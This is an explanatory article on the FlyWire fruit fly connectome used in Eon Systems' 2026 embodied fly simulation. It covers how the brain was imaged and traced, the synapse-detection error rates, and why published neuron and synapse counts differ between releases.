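# The connectome data behind Eon Systems' 2026 fruit fly brain simulation

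## What a connectome records and what a simulation needs

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, which are the sites where one neuron signals chemically to another. FlyWire, a public project, used electron-microscope images to reconstruct the connectome of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. The project counts about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Researchers use the map to look up which neurons contact which. Some have also turned it into a computer model, in which simulated signals travel along the mapped wiring.

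In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected such a model to a simulated body. Its video shows a virtual fly that uses taste to walk towards food, stops to groom when simulated dust settles on it, then walks on and eats. Eon used the brain model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues published in 2024 in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. A few of that model's output neurons steer separate controllers, which move the body.

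The wiring in Eon's simulation comes from FlyWire and describes one adult female fly. The company's own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), credits the published fly connectome and describes the system as "an integration effort". Some coverage wrongly suggested that Eon had mapped a brain itself. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported a co-founder as saying that the startup had mapped the wiring from electron-microscope data. The physiology, meaning how each cell responds electrically to its inputs, came from earlier experiments and models, software predictions, one fitted number and many assumptions.

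### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell with long, thin branches that carry signals. It has a voltage across its outer membrane, and at rest the inside is tens of millivolts below the outside. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down. When it rises past a threshold, a typical neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the branches, and the voltage then returns to near its resting level. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so they carry information through their timing and frequency. Some fly neurons do not spike and instead signal with graded changes in voltage, but the 2024 brain model treats every neuron as spiking.

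When a spike reaches a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, a small molecule that crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. The receptors then shift the receiving cell's voltage either towards the threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the main paper on FlyWire's map, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) assume that neurons releasing acetylcholine excite their targets and that neurons releasing GABA or glutamate inhibit them. This is a rule of thumb, because the effect also depends on the receptor.

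Fly neurons have their cell bodies in a rind near the surface of the brain, away from the synapses, and most of their branches carry both sending and receiving sites. The textbook picture of a signal entering at one end of a cell and leaving at the other therefore fits most of them poorly. A single release site in the fly also usually faces several receiving cells. FlyWire counts each pairing of a sending site with a receiving site as one synapse, so a release site opposite four partners adds four to the total. Counting only release sites would give a much lower number, so two synapse totals for the fly brain may disagree because they count different things.

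Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the fly brain's synapse-bearing tissue has 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, against fewer than one in mammalian cortex. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than roughly a fifth of a micrometre, so it can show the shape of a few labelled neurons but cannot separate every branch from its neighbours. In *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018) called electron microscopy the only method that could resolve all the branches and synapses in a block of brain at once. FlyWire is based on their images, which have pixels 4 nanometres wide. Light-based methods have improved since then, and the review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) lists them among the techniques that may soon make whole-brain maps routine.

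To image a brain with electron microscopy, technicians must fix it, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into thousands of slices. The images show the shape of the cells at one moment but contain no voltage measurements.

### Synapses are not connections

Dorkenwald and colleagues reserve the word connectome for a wiring diagram of "an entire nervous system, or at least an entire brain". They concede that one could reasonably require it to include the nerve cord, which their map lacks. They also distinguish synapses from connections, which press accounts often confuse.

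Suppose neuron A makes seven synapses onto neuron B and two onto neuron C, B makes five onto C, and C makes one back onto A. These fifteen synapses form only four connections, because a connection is an ordered pair of neurons together with all the synapses from the first to the second. A to C and C to A count separately because the signals run in opposite directions.

Researchers often drop weak connections before they analyse a map, because the software that finds synapses makes mistakes. One false synapse between two cells is quite possible, but five are unlikely if the errors are independent. For most analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore count only connections of five or more synapses. By that standard, the toy network keeps the connections from A to B and from B to C and loses the other two. The real map has 54.5 million synapses and about 2.7 million connections of five or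 more synapses. The strongest connection has over 2,400 synapses.

The wiring of one fly seems mostly representative of flies in general. FlyWire's researchers compared their map with an earlier map of part of another female's brain and found that the numbers of cells of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. However, the main cells of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, vary a good deal more, and male and female brains have known differences.

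### The parts of the fly's nervous system

The fly's central nervous system has two main parts, the brain and the ventral nerve cord, which are joined through the neck. The brain fills much of the head and consists of a central brain with an optic lobe on either side. The optic lobes process signals from the eyes. The ventral nerve cord lies in the body and, like a spinal cord, coordinates the legs and wings.

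Most of the 139,255 neurons in FlyWire's map are involved in vision. Of the total, 77,536 lie wholly within the optic lobes and the small relay station for the three simple eyes on top of the head, while 32,388 lie wholly within the central brain. Another 8,053 carry visual signals into the central brain, and only 524 run the other way. Most of the rest are sensory neurons, including about 11,000 from the compound eyes.

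Comparatively few neurons run through the neck. Dorkenwald and colleagues count 1,303 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and 2,362 ascending neurons, which carry signals back. The imaged tissue ends before the nerve cord begins, so the map shows a descending neuron's inputs in the brain but not its connections in the nerve cord. A simulation built on this map can work out whether a descending neuron for turning has fired, but the map lacks the wiring needed to work out how the legs respond.

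Feeding is an exception. Taste neurons run from the mouthparts into the lower part of the central brain, and the motor neurons that move the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, also start in the brain. One of them, MN9, lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The whole path from sugar to movement, apart from the muscle, is therefore inside the imaged volume, and Shiu and colleagues give this as a reason for starting with feeding.

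Maps that include the nerve cord now exist. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced one of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons, and mentioned a recent map of a female fly's brain and cord. Eon's demonstration predates that announcement and uses a map of the brain alone. Eon says adding the nerve cord would be a useful extension.

### From a wiring list to a running network

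The 2024 brain model represents each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models that produce spikes. A single voltage describes nearly all of the neuron's state. Incoming spikes raise or lower this voltage, and between spikes it leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, and the voltage resets and stays fixed for about two milliseconds. The model ignores the cell's shape, treating even a neuron with branches across half the brain as a single point.

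The three neurons from before show how much this leaves open, because the same list of fifteen synapses can produce four different outcomes. In a simplified model, each synapse immediately shifts the voltage by one unit, the threshold is six units above rest, and A fires a single spike. B receives seven units and fires. C has received two units from A, but part of that has leaked away by the time B's five units arrive. If 1.5 units are left, C reaches 6.5 and fires. With a faster leak, only half a unit might be left, in which case C reaches 5.5 and stays silent. If B is inhibitory, its five units lower C's voltage instead, and C ends up below rest. If each synapse shifts the voltage by only half a unit, B receives 3.5 units and never fires.

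A working simulation therefore needs several things besides a list of which neurons contact which. The table shows where each of them came from in the 2024 brain model.

| Ingredient | What it settles | Origin in the 2024 brain model |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Who contacts whom, and with how many synapses | FlyWire's map |
| Sign | Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets | A transmitter prediction from the images, plus a rule |
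| Strength | How far one synapse moves the voltage | One fitted number for every synapse in the brain |
| Time constants | How fast voltages leak, how long a synapse acts, how late its effect begins | Earlier fly experiments and models |
| Threshold and reset | When a neuron fires and where its voltage returns | An earlier fly model |
| Input | Which neurons receive outside stimulation, and how much | The experimenters' choice |
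| Readout | Which neurons' activity stands for behaviour | The experimenters' choice, guided by known functions |

Only the first row is strictly wiring. The sign comes partly from the same images, since software infers the transmitter from them, but whether that transmitter excites the receiving neuron depends on that neuron's receptors.

Strength is probably the most contestable entry. The model uses the number of synapses in a connection to set its strength, so A's effect on B would be three and a half times its effect on C. Dorkenwald and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a connection with many synapses to be physiologically strong, other things being equal. Kyllmann and Keesey are more cautious, and consider the relation between synapse count and functional strength poorly characterised and not necessarily linear. Both positions are compatible with using counts as a first guess,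 but neither establishes that counts measure strength.

Another way to fill the gaps is to fix the wiring and train the unknown quantities until the network performs a task. Shiu and colleagues count 734 free parameters in one such network, compared with one in their own model. A single free parameter leaves little room to tune the model to fit the result, which makes a correct prediction more impressive. But it also forces many thousands of different cells to share the same threshold and leak, whatever their real properties.

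No experiment can run without the items in the last two rows of the table. In the 2024 brain model, all neurons are silent until researchers stimulate some of them, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire all the time. The researchers pick a set of cells, such as the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the mouthparts, make them fire at a chosen rate, and then check how much MN9 fires. They assume that more firing in MN9 makes the fly more likely to lift its proboscis, though they say the exact relation is unknown.

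Researchers have long disagreed about how much of a brain's function can be derived from its wiring. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 event at Columbia University where the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated whether connectomes would be useful at all. Seung, who argued that they could reveal the brain's computations, went on to help lead FlyWire. Kyllmann and Keesey now describe such a simulation as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". That seems a fair description of the 2024 brain model. Eon's version adds further choices at the output, because its readout includes descending neurons whose targets lie outside the map. The company's engineers set by hand how strongly the firing of each of these neurons turns the body or speeds it up.

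## From one fly's brain to traced neurons and synapses, 2018 to 2023

The brain in FlyWire's map came from a seven-day-old female, a cross between two laboratory strains. Zheng and colleagues, at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, prepared several such brains, picked one and released their images of it in 2018. The image volume is called FAFB, for "full adult fly brain". Over the next five years, other groups used software and extensive manual correction to trace the neurons and identify the synapses in the images. Every stage added errors, which carry over into any simulation built on the map.

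### Slicing and imaging the brain

Zheng and colleagues first soaked the brain in glutaraldehyde, a fixative that holds tissue in place by linking its proteins together. They then added osmium and uranium compounds, whose heavy metals bind to membranes and scatter electrons, making the outlines of cells dark in the images. Next, they replaced the water in the tissue with liquid resin, baked the block for a day to harden it for slicing, and checked it for damage with X-rays.

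A diamond knife cut the block into 7,062 slices, each 35 to 40 nanometres thick, in about three weeks. Technicians collected the slices on about 2,400 metal grids, usually three to a grid, where a thin film of plastic and carbon supported them.

A transmission electron microscope passes a beam of electrons through the slice, and a camera on the other side records the image. Standard instruments were too slow for a whole brain. At 4 nanometres a pixel, an image of one slice measures about 187,500 by 87,500 pixels and requires roughly 3,000 separate shots. Zheng and colleagues therefore built microscopes with four cameras and a fast-moving stage, which could image a slice in under seven minutes. They later added a robot that changed the grids. The imaging still took about 16 months and produced 21 million camera images, or about 106 terabytes.

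The smallest unit of the volume, a voxel, is about 4 by 4 by 40 nanometres, so the images are ten times coarser in depth than across. The finest branches of fly neurons are about 40 nanometres wide, the thickness of one slice. A branch that runs straight through the stack appears as a small circle in slice after slice and is fairly easy to follow. A branch that runs sideways may lie within a slice or two, so a single bad slice can leave a gap in it.

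Twelve slices are missing. Six were lost individually, and the other six were lost in two groups of three when the film under a grid tore, leaving gaps of roughly a tenth of a micrometre. About 3% of the camera images were also unusable. Zheng and colleagues note that an earlier volume of a fly larva's nervous system was missing more slices and still supported several major mapping projects.

### Fitting the images together

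Alignment software joined the images within each slice, then matched each slice to its neighbours. Adjacent images within a slice overlap, so the software shifts and slightly warps one until the shared strip matches. Neighbouring slices show different tissue and never match exactly, but they are only 40 nanometres apart and look similar enough for the same method to work. About 250 slices were in the wrong order. To sort them, the team counted matching features between slices, assumed that slices with more in common lay closer together, and looked for the shortest route through the whole set. The team then solved one large system of equations to position every image at once.

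The images were good enough for people to trace neurons by eye. As a test, three teams independently traced the input branches of the same Kenyon cell, one of the main cells of the mushroom body. They agreed on all the thicker branches and differed only where someone had missed a fine twig, which happened about once per 61 micrometres of branch.

But hand tracing was slow. The team spent about 11 hours on each neuron that carries smell signals to the Kenyon cells, tracing it only far enough to identify it. At that rate, the 139,255 neurons now in FlyWire would take more than 700 working years. This estimate is crude, because most of those neurons are much smaller cells in the optic lobes, but mapping the whole brain was still impractical without automatic tracing.

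### Tracing neurons by software and by hand

Software needs better alignment than a human tracer does, so FlyWire's researchers realigned FAFB before segmenting it into separate cells. They trained a neural network to predict how far each patch of one slice had shifted relative to the next. A second network marked the boundaries between cells. Software then grouped the voxels into small fragments and merged neighbouring fragments wherever the second network had found, on average, little sign of a boundary between them.

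Automatic segmentation makes two kinds of mistake. A false split detaches a piece of a branch from its neuron, and a false merge fuses parts of two cells into one. In FlyWire, proofreaders compare a cell's three-dimensional shape with the original images and join or cut pieces as needed.

FlyWire opened to fly researchers in 2019. At first, laboratories mostly corrected the neurons they were studying. Teams organised from Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the rest, with staff from two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and Ariadne in Switzerland. Volunteers also helped, many of them players of Eyewire, an online neuron-tracing game. The professional proofreaders practised on more than 200 test cells each, on average, before they edited the real data. Hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories took part, and over 200 of them made more than 100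 edits each. Dorkenwald and colleagues posted a first account of the whole-brain map in July 2023.

The professional teams started with every fragment in the central brain that contained a cell nucleus. They then took the remaining fragments in order of synapse count, down to 100 synapses, and finally any smaller ones with at least one connection of 15 or more synapses. Throughout, they concentrated on each neuron's backbone (its thicker branches) and added fine twigs only when they came across them or a researcher had asked for them.

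By version 783 of the map, proofreaders had made 3,013,513 edits. Dorkenwald and colleagues timed a sample of 29,135 tasks, found an average of 79 seconds per edit, and estimated the total work at about 33 person-years, or 66,000 hours. They call this estimate rough because many people corrected and analysed cells in the same sitting. The hemibrain, an earlier map of about half the central brain of another female, took more work, with 50 person-years spent on around 20,000 largely complete neurons.

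### Finding the synapses

FlyWire combined two sets of automatic synapse predictions that other researchers had already made from the FAFB images, because marking the synapses by hand would have taken too long. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, the main paper on the hemibrain, estimates that checking that map's synapses one by one would have taken more than 230 working years.

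The first set, about 244 million candidate synapses, comes from *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset* (Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues, 2021). The paper's neural network estimates whether each voxel belongs to the receiving side of a synapse. If it does, the network also outputs an arrow pointing to the sending side. The arrow's two ends, one in each cell, form a candidate synapse with a known direction. The method suits flies because several arrows can lead back to the same release site.

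The training data were three cubes, each 5 micrometres on a side, with 1,965 synapses that people had marked. All three came from the calyx, the part of the mushroom body where smell signals arrive. Together they make up about 1/47,000 of the brain's synapse-bearing tissue. Synapses elsewhere may look different, so a detector can miss them. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which describes a later map of a male fly, reports this problem in the lamina, the outermost layer of the optic lobe. Some sending sites there had an unfamiliar shape, and the detector missed many synapses until the researchers retrained it on examples from the lamina.

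Heinrich, Funke and colleagues (2018) supplied the second set in *Synaptic Cleft Segmentation in Non-Isotropic Volume Electron Microscopy*. Their network detects the synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between the two cells. It estimates how far each voxel lies inside or outside a cleft, which worked better in their tests than a yes-or-no label. Its first layers work within single slices, because the voxels are much longer in depth than across the slice, and later layers combine information across slices. The team processed the whole brain in under five days with 48 graphics processors.

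They checked the whole-brain result mostly by eye. The network correctly found no clefts in bundles of long-distance fibres or in the outer layer of cell bodies, and a blurred version of its output resembled a light-microscope image of another fly's stained synapses. This is decent evidence that the overall distribution is right, but it doesn't show how many individual synapses the network identified correctly, and the paper gives no precision or recall.

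FlyWire uses the clefts to filter the candidates. Software draws a line between the two points of each candidate and takes the highest cleft value along that line as its cleft score. A real synapse has to cross a cleft, so it should score high. Dorkenwald and colleagues discarded candidates that scored 50 or less, duplicates, and candidates with an end outside any traced fragment. That cut the 244 million candidates to about 130 million.

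Raising such a cutoff removes false synapses but also discards some real ones. Precision is the share of reported synapses that are real, and recall is the share of real synapses that the software reports. Suppose a piece of tissue holds 100 real synapses. With a low cutoff, the software might report 130 synapses, of which 90 are real, for a precision of 69% and a recall of 90%. With a higher cutoff, it might report 85, of which 75 are real, which raises precision to 88% but lowers recall to 75%.

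Buhmann and colleagues tested their detector in four brain regions, and its performance varied between them. A later paper, *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, describes the same network design retrained on a bee brain. The retrained network's F-scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 in three regions, and the paper describes them as comparable to those of Buhmann and colleagues in the fly. If precision and recall were both 0.7, three in ten reported synapses would be false and three in ten real ones would be missing.

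The detector used for *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a more recent map of another fly, had a precision of 0.68 but a recall of 0.95 in a test block from the mushroom body. That map averages 139 outgoing connections per Kenyon cell, compared with 213 in FAFB with the cutoff at 50, and its makers interpret the gap as a sign that their detector misses some connections. The number of synapses counted for a fly neuron therefore depends partly on the detection software.

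Error rates like these are less alarming because most analyses drop weak connections, usually those with fewer than five synapses. FlyWire researchers working on the optic lobes found a minimum of two sufficient. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* explains that the central brain needs more care because most cell types there consist of one neuron on each side of the brain, whereas a typical optic lobe type has many cells to compare. A minimum count also gives less protection where an entire cell is hard to read, because the detector may make the same mistake along its whole length.

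### What the map leaves out

To check the tracing, expert proofreaders reviewed 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain a second time. The dataset also included neurons flagged as suspicious, and the experts did not know which neurons were flagged and which were random. Measured by volume, the original versions scored 99.2% against the corrected ones. This suggests that the backbones were traced well, but twigs take up little volume and carry most of the receiving sites, so a neuron can score very high and still be missing many of its inputs.

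Of the 130 million synapses that software detected, 93.7% have their sending side on a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% have their receiving side on one. The other receiving sites are on small branch fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Only 54.5 million synapses join two proofread neurons, so more than half of those detected are missing from the finished map. More proofreading would help little, since Dorkenwald and colleagues calculate that raising the receiving figure from 44.7% to 50% would mean proofreading over 700,000 more fragments. They expect progress to come from better images and software.

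They also argue that nearly all connections of ten or more synapses survive these losses, though with lower counts. The one fitted strength in the 2024 brain model could make up for the losses only if every connection lost the same share of its synapses. But attachment rates differ between regions, and in the calyx they differ by 6% between the left and right sides of this same brain.

Sensory neurons are a known weak spot in the data. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons whose interior came out almost black, which hides the dark marks of a synapse and interferes with both segmentation and synapse detection. This was much more common in sensory neurons than in neurons confined to the brain. The darkening can also vary within a cell type. In one type of smell-relay neuron, the output branches are dark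 on the left and normal on the right, so the two sides appear to differ in wiring when the difference may be in the staining. Schlegel and colleagues usually left such cells out of their comparisons, but taste neurons cannot easily be left out of a feeding model because its input starts there.

Other damage is more local. The left lamina had partly torn away from the next layer of the optic lobe, which made some of its neurons harder to reconstruct. Some neurons lack a large part of their branches because the main fibre stops abruptly, typically where bundles cross the midline. Proofreaders could sometimes find the missing part by comparing the cell with its counterpart on the other side of the brain.

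### A mirror-image brain

The FAFB images also turned out to be inverted left to right. Three members of the FlyWire consortium noticed that the cell types reaching the asymmetric body, a small structure that differs between the two sides of the brain, appeared to be on the wrong side. The consortium then confirmed that the inversion had happened during imaging. For technical reasons, it could not flip the images, so it corrected the labels instead. A neuron labeled "left" in FlyWire was therefore on the fly's left, even though the images show it on the right.

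The left-right inversion changes no connections, but it matters when someone uses the map to steer a virtual fly. A programmer who infers a neuron's side from its coordinates instead of its label would swap left and right, and the fly might then turn away from food instead of towards it.

### How far one fly represents others

A map of one fly's brain includes both features that flies share and chance differences in how that fly developed. To separate them, Schlegel and colleagues compared three half-brains: the left and right sides of FAFB and the one side covered by the hemibrain. They estimate that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart in FlyWire with a closely matching shape, but they could not re-identify about a third of the cell types proposed from the hemibrain. They suspect that most of these were groupings that made sense in only one brain, and they now define a type as cells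 that resemble a group in another brain more than they resemble any other cell in their own.

Researchers compared the wiring of the hemibrain and FlyWire by looking at links between cell types, where a link means all the synapses from cells of one type to cells of another. Only 53% of the hemibrain's links also appeared in FlyWire. Much of this mismatch is not a difference between flies, since only around 60% of links matched between the two sides of the FlyWire brain. Nearly all of the mismatch involves weak links. A link with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 16% chance of appearing on both sides of FlyWire, while links of more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. These stronger links make up 16% of the total but hold about 79% of the synapses.

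The strength of a link is less reproducible than its existence. Links with 30 synapses in the hemibrain average 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them have fewer than 13 there, and one in twenty has only one or two. The spread is narrower between the two sides of FlyWire, where a quarter of links with 30 synapses on one side have 21 or fewer on the other. Schlegel and colleagues simulated the effect of detection and tracing errors and found that these alone could account for about 65% of the left-right differences. They advise against treating a difference of 30% or less as meaningful. This matters for the 2024 brain model, which uses synapse counts as link strengths.

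Even a strong connection is occasionally missing from the other side of the brain or from another fly. A descending neuron called DNp42 receives 34 synapses from one type of neuron on the right side of FlyWire, but none on the left or in the hemibrain. A connection of that size would pass any ordinary threshold, so a simulation of this brain will include it even though it may be peculiar to one side of one fly.

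The largest known difference is in the mushroom body. FlyWire has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, against 1,917 in the hemibrain, and one subtype is almost twice as numerous. Poor food may partly explain this, since other researchers have found that larvae short of protein grow extra cells of this subtype. Each cell of this subtype in FlyWire receives smell signals from about six types of input neuron, compared with nearly nine in the hemibrain, while the balance of excitation and inhibition is about the same in both. Copying the connections of a typical hemibrain cell into FlyWire's larger population would therefore produce the wrong circuit.

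Schlegel and colleagues ask whether FlyWire has mapped a "snowflake", a brain unlike any other. They conclude that over half of the connections may be unique to this fly but that the core of strong connections is shared. That seems right for the regions they could compare, but the hemibrain almost entirely lacks the lower part of the central brain, where the feeding circuit begins and ends. For that circuit, they could compare the left and right sides of one brain but had no second fly to check against.

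## The FlyWire releases and the figures of 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses

Accounts of Eon's simulation give it either 125,000 or 140,000 neurons. Both figures describe the same fly's brain, but they differ mainly because FlyWire has published two versions of its map. The later one, version 783, has about 11,000 more neurons than version 630. Eon's announcement used a figure that goes back to version 630, while its technical post used one that fits version 783. The figure of 50 million synapses fits both versions, but many accounts call these synapses connections, even though there are far fewer connections than synapses.

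### What a release is

Proofreaders can still correct FlyWire's map, so two researchers who count the same neuron's synapses in the live data a month apart may get different answers. A release freezes the data at one moment under a version number, so that anyone can repeat an analysis on the same neurons and synapses. Version 630 became public in 2023, and Dorkenwald and colleagues call version 783 the second public release. The numbers skip because they count internal snapshots of the database, most of which never become public.

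When proofreaders edit a neuron, the database gives it a new identification number. A list of sugar-sensing neurons made for version 630 may therefore fail to match some of the same cells in version 783, and anyone who moves a brain model to the newer release has to update the identification numbers in such lists first. FlyWire updates cell type names separately, about once a week on its data portal, so two people can use the same version of the wiring data with slightly different labels.

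The files for version 783 are in Princeton University's *FlyWire Whole-brain Connectome Connectivity Data* (2024). The largest file lists all of the roughly 130 million filtered synapses, including those on unattached fragments. Counting the synapses in this file gives more than twice the usual total. Separate files list the proofread neurons and the connections between them.

The connection file lists each pair of neurons once for every brain region in which they form synapses. If neuron A makes three synapses onto neuron B in one region and four in another, the file has two rows for a single connection of seven synapses. A user who deletes every row with fewer than five synapses would lose this connection, so users have to add up the rows for each pair before filtering.

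### Neurons: from 125,000 to 140,000

Version 630 has 127,978 proofread neurons, the number that FlyWire gives for its 2023 preprint. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed the same version in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*. According to the preprint of their paper, the central brain was fully proofread in version 630, but the optic lobes were only about 80% complete, and most of the missing neurons were photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eyes. Version 783 completed the optic lobes and raised the total to 139,255.

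Between the two versions, the number of neurons rose by 9%, but the number of connections with five or more synapses rose by only about 3%. That is roughly eight new connections for each added neuron, compared with an average of about 20 per neuron in version 630. Lin and colleagues did not expect the missing neurons to change their whole-network results much.

The change should matter even less for feeding, since the path from the taste neurons to MN9 runs through the central brain. Unstimulated photoreceptors will also mostly stay silent in the 2024 brain model. But version 783 also includes corrections to neurons that were already in the map. The strongest connection has 2,358 synapses in version 630 and over 2,400 in version 783. Small differences like this carry over into the model's connection strengths.

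The main FlyWire paper, Lin and colleagues' network analysis and the 2024 brain model all appeared in *Nature* on 2 October 2024, but only the main FlyWire paper used version 783. Lin and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2023, when version 630 was the public release. Their abstract describes a connectome of "over 130,000 neurons", which fits the finished map, but the network they analysed was smaller.

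The figure of "more than 125,000 neurons" comes from the abstract of the brain model paper by Shiu and colleagues. The methods section gives the model's exact size as 127,400 neurons, from FlyWire version 630. The abstract calls the map a "central brain connectome", which is misleading because a total above 125,000 must include the optic lobes.

Shiu and colleagues write that their 127,400 neurons are all the proofread neurons in version 630, but the release has 578 more. A similar gap appears in version 783. Eon's published code for running the brain model includes version 783 data files with about 138,600 neurons. *Embodied Drosophila*, a separate open-source project that also uses version 783, gives the exact number as 138,639, which is 616 fewer than in the full release.

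The most likely explanation is that the model's files leave out neurons with no recorded synapses with any other proofread neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues found connections of five or more synapses among 134,181 neurons, which leaves 5,074 without a connection that strong. Several hundred of those could plausibly have no connections at all. If this explanation is right, the gap is harmless, because a neuron without connections cannot affect the rest of the network.

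Other modellers have kept nearly all of these neurons. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) built a network of 139,248 neurons from version 783, seven fewer than the full release. The size of a simulated fly brain therefore depends on both the release and how the modeller prepared the files.

Eon Systems' technical post gives "approximately 140,000" neurons, which is a fair rounding of either 138,639 or 139,255 but a poor one of 127,400. FlyWire also rounds its total to 140,000.

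### Synapses and connections

The figure of 50 million synapses is rounded from the 54.5 million between proofread neurons in version 783. The 2023 preprint also gave a total of about 50 million, so readers can't tell from this figure which version someone used.

Shiu and colleagues and Eon both refer to 50 million "synaptic connections". *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, shortens this to 50 million connections. If a connection means a pair of connected neurons, the number is much lower and depends on whether weak connections count.

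Dorkenwald and colleagues count 2,700,513 connections of at least five synapses in version 783. The preprint by Lin and colleagues gives 2,701,601 for the same version, about 0.04% more, and neither paper explains the difference. The count for version 630 is 2,613,129.

Without a minimum number of synapses per connection, there are about 15 million connections. This figure comes from *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), in which Wang, Theilman and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories moved the 2024 brain model onto Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed for networks of spiking neurons. They describe the network as having roughly 140,000 neurons and 15 million synapses, but each of these "synapses" combines all the synapses from one neuron to another. They do not name the FlyWire release, but their strongest connection has 2,405 synapses,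 which fits version 783 and is too high for version 630.

Combining synapses in this way does not change how the model behaves. All synapses in the model have the same strength and delay, so seven separate synapses from A to B would act at the same moment and have the same combined effect as one link seven times as strong. Combining them saves memory, but it also turns the program's list of synapses into a list of connections, so a count of connections could easily be labeled "synapses".

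Most of the connections in these totals are weak. Lin and colleagues found an average of 12.6 synapses per connection in version 630, counting only connections of five or more synapses. If the average is about the same in version 783, its 2.7 million connections of that size hold roughly 34 million synapses. The other 12 million or so connections share the remaining 20 million synapses, an average of fewer than two each. A five-synapse minimum therefore removes about four-fifths of the connections but less than two-fifths of the synapses. It also reduces the average number of neurons each neuron contacts from about 108 to 19.

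### Does the minimum matter?

Dorkenwald and colleagues call their minimum of five synapses per connection "reasonable but arbitrary". A graph of synapses per connection has no dip between two peaks where a cutoff would naturally fall, as it might if real and false connections formed two separate groups. FlyWire publishes the data without a minimum so that users can choose their own.

The choice of minimum seems to make little difference to general properties of the network. Lin and colleagues varied it and found that measures such as the share of connections that run in both directions did not change substantially. A simulation can be more sensitive to the minimum, because many weak inputs may together push a neuron over its threshold.

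The model that Shiu and colleagues released keeps every connection, while Asis dropped those with fewer than five synapses. Asis was studying how a simulated fly learns to avoid an odour paired with punishment, and measured learning by the change in firing of neurons that promote approach or avoidance. When Asis restored the weak connections, the change for one odour grew from about 11 to 29 spikes per second. With the five-synapse minimum, nearly all the change came from the approach neurons, but without it the avoidance neurons also became more active.

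Asis also tested the version with the minimum against 13 results from the original model. It reproduced eight fully and three partly, and failed to reproduce two. In one of the failures, it responded more weakly to faint sugar signals, which Asis attributes to the missing connections. This network also had altered signs and strengths in its smell pathway, so the test does not isolate the effect of the minimum. The direct comparison of learning is better evidence. It suggests that a simulation with 2.7 million connections can behave quite differently from one with 15 million, even though both come from the same release.

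### The "5M synapses" in Eon's code

The description of Eon's public code lists about 138,000 neurons and "~5M synapses". The neuron count matches the version 783 files, but the synapse count matches none of that version's synapse or connection totals. A minimum of between one and five synapses per connection could leave about 5 million connections, but the released model has no minimum.

The figure is probably a typing error, perhaps 50 million without the zero or 15 million without the one. *Embodied Drosophila* also advertises "5M+" synapses, but this is weak support for the figure because one project may have copied it from the other, or both may have taken it from the same source. Based on Wang and colleagues' count, a version 783 connection table for the 2024 brain model should have about 15 million entries.

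The table lists the main figures and what each one counts.

| Figure | What it counts | Release | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 125,000 neurons | Rounded size of the map behind the 2024 brain model | 630 | Shiu and colleagues, abstract |
| 127,400 neurons | Neurons in the 2024 brain model | 630 | Shiu and colleagues, methods |
| 127,978 neurons | All proofread neurons | 630 | FlyWire's 2023 preprint |
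| About 138,600 neurons | Neurons in the model's updated files | 783 | Eon's public code |
| 139,255 neurons | All proofread neurons | 783 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Approximately 140,000 neurons | Rounded size of the brain model | Not named, fits 783 | Eon Systems, technical post |
| About 130 million synapses | All detected synapses after filtering | 783 | Princeton University |
| 54.5 million synapses | Synapses between proofread neurons, often rounded to 50 million | 783 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
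| About 15 million connections | Connected pairs, no minimum | Not named, fits 783 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2,700,513 connections | Connected pairs with five or more synapses | 783 | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| 2,613,129 connections | Connected pairs with five or more synapses | 630 | Lin and colleagues |
| "~5M synapses" | Probably an error for 50 or 15 million | 783 | Description of Eon's public code |

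### Which release did Eon use?

Eon probably used version 783, but it has not named the release behind the demonstration. Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload* quotes the announcement as describing a model with "more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections". This wording is almost identical to that of the 2024 abstract, and the announcement uses it for the model that Shiu and colleagues published. The match shows where the figures came from but not which files Eon loaded two years later, so it does not establish that Eon used version 630.

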